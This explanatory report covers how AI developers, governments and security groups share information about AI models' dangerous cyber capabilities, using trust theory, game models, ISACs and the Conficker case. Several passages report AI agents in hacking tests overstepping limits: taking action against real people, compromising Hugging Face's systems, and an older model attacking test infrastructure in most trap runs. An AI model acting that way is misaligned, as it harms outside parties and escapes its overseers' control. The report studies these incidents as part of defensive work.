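# Trust and Responsibility in Industry Cooperation on Dangerous AI Cyber Capabilities

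## What must be shared about dangerous AI cyber capabilities, and why does it take trust?

Industry cooperation on dangerous AI cyber capabilities is the exchange of security knowledge among frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), the people who make and maintain software, independent security researchers and governments. A cyber capability is dangerous when a model can find or exploit software flaws, or run attacks, well enough to cause large-scale harm. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and a zero-day while the software's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker does not know it exists. People have shared warnings about vulnerabilities for decades, but AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them. Different organisations each hold part of the knowledge that would help defenders catch up, and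 each has reasons to keep its part private.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it has built, in every run they completed. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by a security company, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but solved none in the hardest class.

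### One discovery, several audiences

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it for the company and reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user asked it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a working attack overnight and had one by morning. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely.

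OpenBSD's maintainers needed the exact fault in the code and a way to reproduce the crash. Rival developers had little use for that detail, but they needed to know that a general-purpose model had reached this level. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it to do so. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a competitor's next model could acquire it in the same way. Security staff at a hospital or a water company needed to know that they should install updates faster. Governments needed to know what the model could do to national infrastructure, preferably before anyone released a similar one. The public, who depend on this software but can't repair it, needed enough information to judge whether the people in charge were coping.

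Anthropic reported flaws to the software's makers and published a general account. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it also held discussions with US officials and gave the model to selected defenders, including its competitors Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. It withheld details of the over 99% of vulnerabilities that had not yet been fixed. Carlini and colleagues concede that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Government testing partly supported the claims. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. That result is evidence of the model's general skill, but it cannot confirm that thousands of particular flaws exist.

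### Five kinds of information

An individual vulnerability is most useful to the software's maker, who can write the fix; everyone else can only install it or work around the flaw. If the details leak before a fix is available, attackers gain a way into every machine that runs the software. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits from only a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and one of these took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Users who have not installed a fix are therefore in more danger once it is published. The established compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes later, usually after a fixed period.

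A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. The model's developer can act on a report of one, and so can rivals if the same trick works on their models. If a jailbreak leaks, anyone with an account can use the dangerous capability, including people who could never have written an exploit themselves. Jailbreaks are also harder to fix completely than ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on further filtering and monitoring to catch what the model lets through. Developers also had no agreed scale of severity in September 2026, when OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Until companies have one, the recipient of a jailbreak report must work out for itself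 how urgent it is.

Signs of attackers' activity include malicious addresses, file fingerprints and patterns in how an account uses a model. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. A developer who notices such a customer can close the account, but the customer may then open one with a competitor. The competitor and the operators of the networks under attack could act on a warning. If the warning leaks, the attackers learn which of their habits gave them away. A leak may also expose innocent customers, since the evidence can come from private conversations with a model.

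Measured capabilities are the results of tests such as those on Mythos Preview and Astra. Governments and defenders can use them to prepare, and other developers can use them to decide what to test their own models for. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the cyber level in its safety framework at which a model can, for example, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. How much time such a warning gives governments and defenders depends on how fast other developers catch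 up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A leaked test score can't be used to attack anything, but thieves can learn from it which model is worth stealing, and competitors can learn how far behind they are. A bigger danger may be that people misread it. OpenAI's experts reported that Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, and run commands on the host computer. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it ran its own browser test with the sandbox disabled. The two findings come from different set-ups, and someone who received only the headline numbers could not reconcile them.

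Insiders also disagree about whether the measured progress was steady or sudden. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI companies support, testified that the models of spring 2026 were on a trend visible for nearly two years and that policymakers had known too little about it. Carlini and colleagues saw a leap. Anthropic's previous model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an exploit fails if any one of its steps fails, so steady progress on the steps can produce an abrupt rise in working exploits. A government that sees only general coding scores would miss that rise until it had happened.

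Accidents are cases in which a model causes harm, or nearly does, without anyone intending it. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed one in August 2026. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had given AI agents internet access for a cyber test, and that in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. OpenAI had a similar accident when agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

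The victim of an accident needs to know at once. Other laboratories that run similar tests need to know soon after, mainly so they can learn how it happened. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident into traps, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. A competitor could build the same traps if it knew how the accident had happened. However, a full account could also show an attacker how the agents got out, and it may supply evidence against the organisation that wrote it. Unlike a leaked vulnerability, which mostly harms the software's users, a leaked accident report may mostly harm that organisation.

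### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often conflate when discussing AI risk. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. Incident response means containing the incident and recovering from it.

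| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | The reporting company, regulators, oversight bodies | The developer's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |
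| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

In a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, response means stopping the agents and securing the damaged systems. Reporting means notifying the authority the law names, if the event meets the legal threshold. Sharing means telling other laboratories how agents in a test came to attack an outside organization, and it can also cover near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

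Reporting usually rests on a legal duty, so it can go ahead even between parties who dislike each other. Sharing is mostly voluntary and reciprocal, and the Forum argues that it therefore depends heavily on trust, since companies hold back when they fear that what they say will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. The brief therefore warns against designs in which joining a sharing group triggers a duty to report. The Forum itself runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members and has no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a workshop at the US standards agency.

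The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting duties would bind, so its preference for narrow, carefully defined duties serves their interests. Its argument about incentives is still plausible, but it does not show that voluntary sharing would reveal the facts a company most wants to hide. The brief also notes that receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them, which is true of any reporting system.

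### Trust, assurance and responsibility

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account of trust in organisations, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Applied to security information, trust is the willingness to risk harm from another party because one expects it to act competently, fairly and as promised.

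Mayer and colleagues trace that expectation to three judgements about the other party. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, which does not carry over from one field to another. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A developer deciding whether to give a government agency a list of unrepaired flaws would ask whether the agency can keep the list secure, whether officials care what happens to the company and its customers, and whether they will stick to acceptable rules, such as using the list for repairs and not for espionage. Doubt about any one of these judgements can be enough to stop the transfer, since an honest software maker, for example, may still have nobody free to write the fix.

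Under the model, integrity should matter most early in a relationship, because one can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through direct dealings. Mayer and colleagues offered this as a proposition to be researched, and it concerned individuals inside organisations. Extending it to companies and governments takes care, because the official who made a promise may have left by the time it falls due.

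Being predictable is not enough to earn trust. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know exactly what to expect, so they bring none. A regulator who fined every company that admitted a weakness would get the same result.

People can also cooperate without trust when they have assurance, meaning that rules, checks, penalties or the other side's own interests make betrayal unlikely. They then risk little by cooperating, whatever they think of the other side's character. Carlini and colleagues used a limited form of assurance. For some of the flaws they could not describe, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The string does not reveal the document, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the string and check that it matches. Readers will then be able to confirm that Anthropic held those findings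 in April 2026 without taking its word for it. Until then, they cannot use the hash to judge how serious the flaws are, and it cannot make a maintainer repair a flaw or keep quiet about it. Penalties are also limited, because if one of forty recipients leaks a secret, the source may never be identified.

Responsibility is the duty to handle dangerous knowledge with care and to answer for the result. Each party's duties differ. Someone who finds a vulnerability should check that it is real, tell those who can fix it, and keep the details from others in the meantime. Anthropic set itself a maximum wait of 135 days (90 plus 45) between reporting a vulnerability and publishing it. It also paid professionals to validate each report by hand, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with bad ones. In 198 reviewed reports, the professionals' severity rating exactly matched the model's 89% of the time.

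The developer of a model is responsible for its capabilities, no matter who finds the flaws. It has to measure what the model can do, contain it both during development and after release, and warn others in time. OpenAI distinguishes between harm from malicious people using the model and harm from the model taking unauthorised actions. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defences against unauthorised actions by the model. In April 2026, Anthropic was both the developer and the finder of flaws, so it judged how dangerous its model was and decided how much outsiders would learn about it.

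Anyone who accepts the information takes on a duty to use it only for the agreed purpose and to pass it no further than agreed. The Forum's members, for example, may use what they learn from one another only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. A recipient who can repair a flaw also has a duty to do so, but repairs were lagging by April 2026. Makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because validating each report by hand delayed telling them about it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called on organisations well beyond software makers to act, warning that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. Most of these will never receive a confidential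 report and can protect themselves only by installing the fixes that others write.

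## Why would a company keep quiet about a danger, and does trust change that?

A company that reports a danger takes on the work and risk of reporting it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a cloud provider discovers that attackers got into its systems through a flaw in a common firewall. A warning would help every other firm that runs the same firewall. But the provider has already closed the hole in its own systems, so the warning wouldn't improve its defences. Sending it would take staff time and tell others about an embarrassing breach.

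### The price of a warning

A company may keep quiet because the recipient could leak its report. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003, both involving CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. Next Generation Software Services reported vulnerabilities to CERT, then accused it of passing the details to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents on a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the specifics to a public mailing list. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the first case raised doubts about CERT's integrity and the second about its ability, and a company deciding whether to report has to worry about both.

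Bad publicity can cost a company more than the breach itself. After hackers broke into the online retailer Egghead.com in 2000, a customer backlash contributed to its bankruptcy. In 2002, technology executives told the research firm Jupiter Media Metrix that they worried more about the effect of breaches on consumer confidence than about the direct financial losses.

Companies also worry about liability, since a report to the government may become public through a freedom-of-information request or help somebody sue them. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 American industry groups were pressing Congress to extend existing liability safeguards.

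Reporting a flaw can also help a competitor, which may fix the same flaw without paying to find it, or use the news to win over nervous customers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) point out in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that if a firm's profits rise when its competitor suffers a breach, that alone gives it some reason to withhold a warning.

Even a company that faces none of these risks may keep quiet to save itself the effort, because members of a sharing group can often receive warnings without contributing any. Economists call this free riding. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said their company notified an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which companies in one sector exchange security information.

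### Two firms that do not compete

Gordon and colleagues built a model to find out whether firms would share if rivalry played no part. Two firms each spend money to protect one set of data. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The chance also falls with the partner's spending, to the extent that the partner shares what it has learned. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to minimise its total expected cost:

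P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here P₁ is the probability of a breach, L₁ is the loss if one happens, and θ₂ is the fraction of firm 2's security knowledge that it shares. The loss is fixed, whatever happens to the other firm. Sharing itself costs nothing, and nobody can misuse what they learn.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 on its own, and an outside body makes both share half of what they know, then by Gordon and colleagues' formula each spends about 6.7 and receives knowledge worth another 3.3. Both firms are as safe as before but spend a third less.

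Under other assumptions about how spending reduces risk, sharing can make the firms safer or less safe. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own budget by more than the partner's knowledge makes up for. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more than it expects to lose. The model does not include the customers whose data the firm holds, who might view the result differently.

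All of this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. Suppose that firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 carries on. Firm 2 has to go back to spending 10. Firm 1 now benefits from half of that larger sum, so it needs to spend only 5 of its own money instead of 6.7. Firm 2 gets nothing in return for its openness, and Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms free to choose would share nothing at all. (The paper prints the inequality for this result with the sign reversed, but its reasoning and its wording both imply that a firm's costs rise as it shares more.)

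In this model, a firm keeps quiet because sharing leads its partner to spend less on security, which leaves the partner with less to teach it. Fear of leaks or embarrassment plays no part. Trusting the partner to keep secrets would therefore not help. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both behaved as well as possible. Each firm would then have a financial reason to help prevent the other's breaches. But to set the subsidy, the body would have to know how every member's spending affects its risk, which Gordon and colleagues acknowledge is an extreme assumption.

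### Two firms that do

Gal-Or and Ghose add competition by modeling two firms that sell similar products. Each firm decides how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then both set their prices. The more a firm shares, the more likely customers are to hear about its breaches and leave, some of them for the competitor. Sharing also has two benefits, both for the recipient. The recipient spends less to reach a given level of security, and its customers feel safer because they know it is learning from others in the industry.

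A firm that shares a security report with a competitor benefits indirectly. The report makes the competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor can charge more, and the sharer can then raise its own price with less fear of losing customers. This benefit is largest when customers see the two products as near substitutes, because firms in those markets would otherwise cut prices hardest. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that firms share more when competition is closer. They also find that larger firms share more, since a firm with more sales gains more from any investment in security. If the products did not compete at all, the sharer would lose this benefit but still risk leaks.

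In this model, a firm that shares or invests more leads the other to do the same, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model one firm's effort displaces the other's. A firm that commits before its competitor joins will share more than it would if both decided at once, because it expects the newcomer to follow. Sharing raises total welfare, even though part of the gain to firms comes from weaker price competition, which is one reason such groups interest antitrust lawyers. But firms left to themselves share less than would be best for the industry, which is in turn less than would be best for society.

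The two papers thus point in opposite directions on whether competition keeps firms quiet. Gordon and colleagues leave rivalry out of their equations, but in their discussion they call it an additional motive for holding back. Gal-Or and Ghose's more hopeful result requires customers to respond to sharing by buying more from the recipient; if they buy less, the firms share nothing. Sharing also survives when the recipient saves a fixed sum, but if it saves money on every unit it sells, a report lets it cut its prices, and the free riding that Gordon and colleagues describe can return.

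AI developers probably don't meet these conditions. Few customers know which developers exchange reports of jailbreaks, let alone choose a model on that basis. Some safeguard costs also grow with use, because a developer that filters requests has to filter every one. Teaching a competitor to filter requests more cheaply would help that competitor undercut the developer's prices.

### The same two firms, month after month

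Both models describe a single round of decisions, but companies usually deal with each other again. If one company keeps quiet about a danger, others may not warn it about dangers later. The following game, with invented numbers, illustrates how that prospect combines with trust.

Each month, two firms decide whether to send each other a report on what they have learned. A firm gains b from the other's report and loses c by preparing its own. With probability q, the recipient misuses or leaks the report, and the sender loses L. Sharing therefore reduces the sender's payoff by c + qL on average. A firm's own report brings it no immediate benefit, so neither firm would share if they made this decision only once.

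Now suppose that they meet every month, and that a single failure to share ends cooperation for good. While both share, each earns b − c − qL a month. A firm that cheats receives b once, pays nothing, and gets nothing afterwards. Its choice depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next month's earnings relative to this month's. The factor is low when a firm is impatient or suspects that the relationship will soon end. Permanent sharing is worth (b − c − qL)/(1 − δ). Sharing can last only if this is at least b, which works out as:

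δ ≥ (c + qL)/b

With b = 10, c = 2 and L = 40, the results are as follows.

| Chance of misuse (q) | Average cost of sharing | Net gain per month | Lowest discount factor at which sharing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0 | Out of reach |

A firm that distrusts another assigns a high probability, q, to misuse. When firms put q at 5%, they keep sharing even if they value next month less than half as much as this one. At 15%, they stop sharing if the relationship has a one-in-four chance of ending each month. At 20%, sharing brings no net gain, so patience makes no difference. The decision depends on the sender's estimate of q, so a careful recipient with a bad reputation will be told as little as a careless one.

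Trust is only one way to lower the threshold. At q = 0.15, the threshold is 0.8. Legal protection that halved the damage from misuse would alone lower it to 0.5. Making reports twice as useful would alone lower it to 0.4, and making them free to prepare would alone lower it to 0.6. A company may therefore start to share more without trusting its partners any more than before.

The game assumes each firm can see at once whether the other has shared, but in practice a company that reports nothing may have found nothing. Partners that punish every silence will end some honest partnerships, but if they never punish silence, a company can hide its worst discoveries and report trivial ones. The game also treats misuse as a matter of chance. In reality, the recipient chooses whether to misuse a report, and the prospect of future reports gives it a reason not to, so q should fall when both sides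 expect a long relationship. Companies can also learn about q by sharing something harmless first.

The model also leaves out competition and the people whose software stays vulnerable when nobody shares. A high discount factor makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because neither firm has a reason to start sharing if each expects the other to stay silent.

### What Swiss security managers reported

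Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, asked people who exchange real security information what they do and why. They surveyed the 424 members of the closed user group of MELANI-net, Switzerland's national ISAC, which the government and private industry run together. The members are senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at their organisations, many of which operate critical infrastructure. No Swiss law required them to share. In late 2017, 262 members responded, and 188 answered enough questions for the main statistical models.

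Mermoud and colleagues measured the frequency and intensity of sharing. For frequency, managers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that, for example, they often shared their experience or documents with the network. For intensity, they said how often they commented on information others had shared, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time". The average frequency score was 2.68, a little below the neutral midpoint, and the average answer on commenting fell between "rarely" and "occasionally".

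| What the manager believed or expected | Link with frequency | Link with intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' security knowledge is reliable and useful ("trust") | Positive | None found |
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | Negative | Negative |
| Others will help in return | Positive | Positive |
| Sharing will bring pay, a bonus or job security | Positive | None found |
| Sharing reduces security risks | None found | Positive |
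| Sharing improves one's reputation | None found | None found |

Trust and effort had links of similar size with how often managers shared knowledge. A manager who scored one point higher on trust scored about 0.30 higher on frequency, and one who scored a point higher on effort scored about 0.23 lower. Effort had the clearest link of any factor with the intensity of sharing, while the survey detected no link between trust and intensity. Managers who trusted their colleagues' knowledge also shared with less regard to pay or promotion, so this kind of trust may partly replace personal rewards. But the expectation of help in return mattered just as much to managers with high trust as to those with low trust.

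The survey measures trust narrowly, covering colleagues' ability but little of their goodwill or integrity. Managers answered four questions about whether colleagues' security knowledge was reliable, effective, useful and able to reduce the risk of breaches. A fifth question was about whether colleagues would refrain from taking advantage of what a manager shared with them, but Mermoud and colleagues dropped it because the answers did not fit the statistical pattern of the others. In the terms of the game, the remaining questions are closer to b, the value of the other side's reports, than to q.

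The network was also a poor place to study the effects of fear, because every member had passed a background check and a government clearance before joining. People whom the others had strong reasons to distrust were probably not there. And because Mermoud and colleagues surveyed everyone at a single point in time, they can't tell whether trust leads to sharing. Managers who share often may get good information back and come to respect their colleagues for it. Mermoud and colleagues call for controlled experiments to find out.

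### The fall of Automated Indicator Sharing

American records of what organisations sent are firmer evidence than what managers say about themselves. In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service through which computers exchange cyber threat indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as malicious addresses) in real time. The yearly figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, Homeland Security.

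| Year | Indicators shared (millions) | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.6 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 18 | 87 |

In a September 2024 report quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general said the 93% fall between 2020 and 2022 happened largely because one important federal agency stopped contributing. That agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into the shared one. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports the effect on the part of the service reserved for federal bodies, where the number of indicators dropped from 9,484,158 in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

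The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA stopped promoting the service in May 2022 and never explained why. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. The lack of promotion may well have kept newcomers away, but it can't explain the whole decline, because the service had already lost about 150 participants, half of its total, by 2021. The published findings do not make clear why they left. The volume of indicators held up fairly well that year because the biggest contributor did not leave until later.

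That agency's departure looks like a case of distrust, since an agency that withholds data over security concerns presumably doubts the recipient's ability to protect it. But the inspector general did not name the agency or describe the concerns, and the same wording could refer to a technical mismatch between two systems.

The 2024 recovery is no better a measure of trust. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, about a seventh of the actual figure. The number of participants stayed at about a third of its peak.

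### Usefulness, staff time and legal cover

Perhaps companies say little because sharing is seldom worth the trouble, and trust has little to do with it. Much of the American evidence fits that view, since it suggests reasons an organisation could leave a sharing service without distrusting anyone. CISA wrote in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that commercial products now meet most organisations' needs for threat information, and that security staff value context and precision more than volume. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had found only limited progress on the quality of the indicators while participation was still growing. By 2025, according to CISA officials, recipients were struggling to pick out the indicators that mattered to their own sector, and some federal bodies said they had nothing distinctive to contribute.

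Less is known about what users think. For its 2025 review, the inspector general's office asked 135 participants for feedback and received it from 10, all in the private sector. Those it interviewed called the service useful and effective. People who have stopped using a service rarely answer questions about it, so the other 125 may be less satisfied.

Staff time matters in both countries. CISA officials told the inspector general that federal bodies lacked the money and staff to do the work, that many commercial security tools did not support the required file format, and that some bodies were reluctant to spend resources preparing data for outsiders. The Swiss managers who found sharing laborious shared less on both measures. The platform that brought the American totals back up forwards what its customers have already contributed, so each extra indicator must take it very little work.

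Legal protection explains less of the decline. The law that protects American companies when they share indicators was in force throughout the years when participation collapsed, so it was clearly not enough, though it may still be necessary. The law expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* Monthly figures from before, during and after that gap would be a good test of whether the law is necessary, but the inspector general's counts are yearly and stop at 2024.

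Some behaviour is difficult to explain without trust. CISA officials reported that federal bodies were still reluctant to put indicators into the public collection and that some would share only with other federal bodies. An indicator is equally accurate in either collection and takes about the same work to prepare, so the main difference is who will see it. Some bodies have rules that limit sharing to their own sector, which may explain some of these choices, but such rules often reflect an earlier judgement about whom to trust. Participation kept falling even after an upgrade in March 2022 let contributors hide their identity. Anonymous contributors still have to worry about what recipients will do with the information.

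How much trust matters probably depends on how much a leak would harm the sender. For most indicators, the harm would be fairly small. If L in the game is 4 instead of 40, a rise in the chance of misuse from 5% to 20% moves the threshold only from 0.22 to 0.28, and a company will decide mainly on usefulness and effort. With L at 40, the same rise ends sharing. An unrepaired zero-day or a frank account of an accident is closer to the case where L is 40. Evidence from a service for routine indicators therefore understates how much trust matters in exchanges about dangerous AI capabilities.

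The Swiss managers' habits fit this reasoning. A member of MELANI-net who wants to know more about a threat leaves a short comment on the network's message board, then meets another manager in person, over lunch or at a small conference, to exchange the details. Each manager decides whom to meet and how much to say. Mermoud and colleagues asked mostly about comments on the board and contributions to the network as a whole, so their figures explain little about why one manager confided in another.

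## Which arrangements have got rival companies to share security information?

A bank that sends a warning to thousands of other financial firms doesn't know exactly who will read it, so it needs some protection. Information-sharing bodies have offered several kinds since well before the current AI models. Some hide the sender's name or admit only people whom the members already know. Others shut out companies that contribute nothing, or label each message with limits on who may pass it on.

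### FS-ISAC and the unnamed sender

The United States has 20 information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) for particular industries, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Threat Integration*, and proposals for an AI ISAC would add another. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, has a community of more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, limit full membership to regulated banks, other regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can take part on separate terms, but can't see the members' alerts or join their chat. Small American institutions can choose to receive only critical warnings. Regulators, who share a separate forum with central banks, may not use the members' channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect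 the regulators' own systems. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about a failure without also telling the regulators who could fine it.

FS-ISAC acts as a middleman for anonymous submissions. A member's analyst logs in and files a report. FS-ISAC's systems check that the report comes from a real member, pull out the technical indicators and compare them with other sources. Its staff then assess the submission and send out an alert that does not name the member unless it has agreed to be named. Readers know that a vetted member supplied the warning but not which one. FS-ISAC also promises to pass nothing to its government partners without the sender's explicit permission. Its rules for the regulators' forum, *The Central Bank and Regulator Supervisor Forum (CERES)*, state that the purpose of anonymity is to assure senders that a submission "will pose no competitive threat".

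The bank now has to trust FS-ISAC's staff and systems instead of 5,000 firms. The protection is incomplete, because a detailed account of an unusual breach may identify the victim even without a name, and a court can order a member to hand over what it has received. Under the rules, the member should warn FS-ISAC first, where the law allows, so that the affected firms can try to block or limit the order.

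Anonymity also makes it hard for members to reward others for sharing information or shame them for not doing so. Contributing is voluntary for every class of member, though FS-ISAC offers a modest incentive by considering how much people have shared when it chooses members of the committees that set its regional threat levels.

Members pay for all this through annual dues. FS-ISAC bases them on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges from measures such as assets and revenue. The *Become a Member* page of the retail and hospitality ISAC (RH-ISAC) lists annual fees from $550 for companies with revenue under $100 million to $44,000 for those above $20 billion. A firm that never shares information still helps pay the analysts who sort other members' reports.

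### The Conficker Working Group

In early 2009 a much smaller group formed to fight Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that had been spreading through Windows machines since November 2008. Each infected machine generated 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author only had to register one of those addresses to send orders to any machine that checked it. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, so they could predict them and register them first. Doing this every day required Microsoft, competing antivirus companies and the registries that run domains such as .com and .info to work from the same lists.

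*Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history by The Rendon Group commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members. The working group began as a mailing list on 28 January 2009, and nearly everyone on it knew each other. Newcomers got in if people in the same social networks could vouch for them. One member estimated that 80–90% of the names would also appear on the lists of other such efforts. The need for someone to vouch for them kept strangers out, including some who could have helped. A researcher who joined more than a month after the official launch recalled that "nobody invited us".

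The group's members knew one another but were still commercial rivals. The addresses the group registered led to servers that recorded every infected machine that contacted them, and a company could use that record to sell clean-up services to the machines' owners. The group therefore stored the data at Georgia Tech, a university the members regarded as neutral, and some companies limited how others could use their share of the data.

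By 12 February the group had registered every address Conficker would use for the next ten days. Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day across 116 top-level domains, most of them country domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, and it blocked every address on 1 April, the day the new version began contacting them. In March it had missed two or three addresses (the history gives both figures), which allowed some machines to upgrade to the new version.

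The amount of harm the group prevented is harder to judge. When the history was written, at least five million computers were still infected and nobody had identified the malware's author. On 8 April the author used direct links between infected machines, which blocking addresses could not stop, to install fake security software on some of them. The Rendon Group also notes that the author does not seem to have tried very hard. The case is stronger evidence that rivals can cooperate quickly than that their cooperation prevented a disaster.

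Relations with the US government were poor. Most members who raised the subject said that the group gave the government information and got nothing back, and one called the arrangement "a one way street that doesn't work". Law-enforcement agencies from several countries had people on the mailing lists but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. Members also learned that officials had copied their research word for word into classified briefings without credit. They found this disrespectful. It was also risky, because an official who read both the original and the copy could mistake the copy for independent confirmation.

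A few members did get information back through officials they knew personally. One interviewee pointed out that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency had no settled way of classifying information for release to outsiders, so some of the silence may have been due to procedure rather than bad faith. The group kept sharing anyway. Its members were volunteers who badly wanted to stop this worm, and they might have been less patient over a lesser threat.

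### The Cyber Threat Alliance

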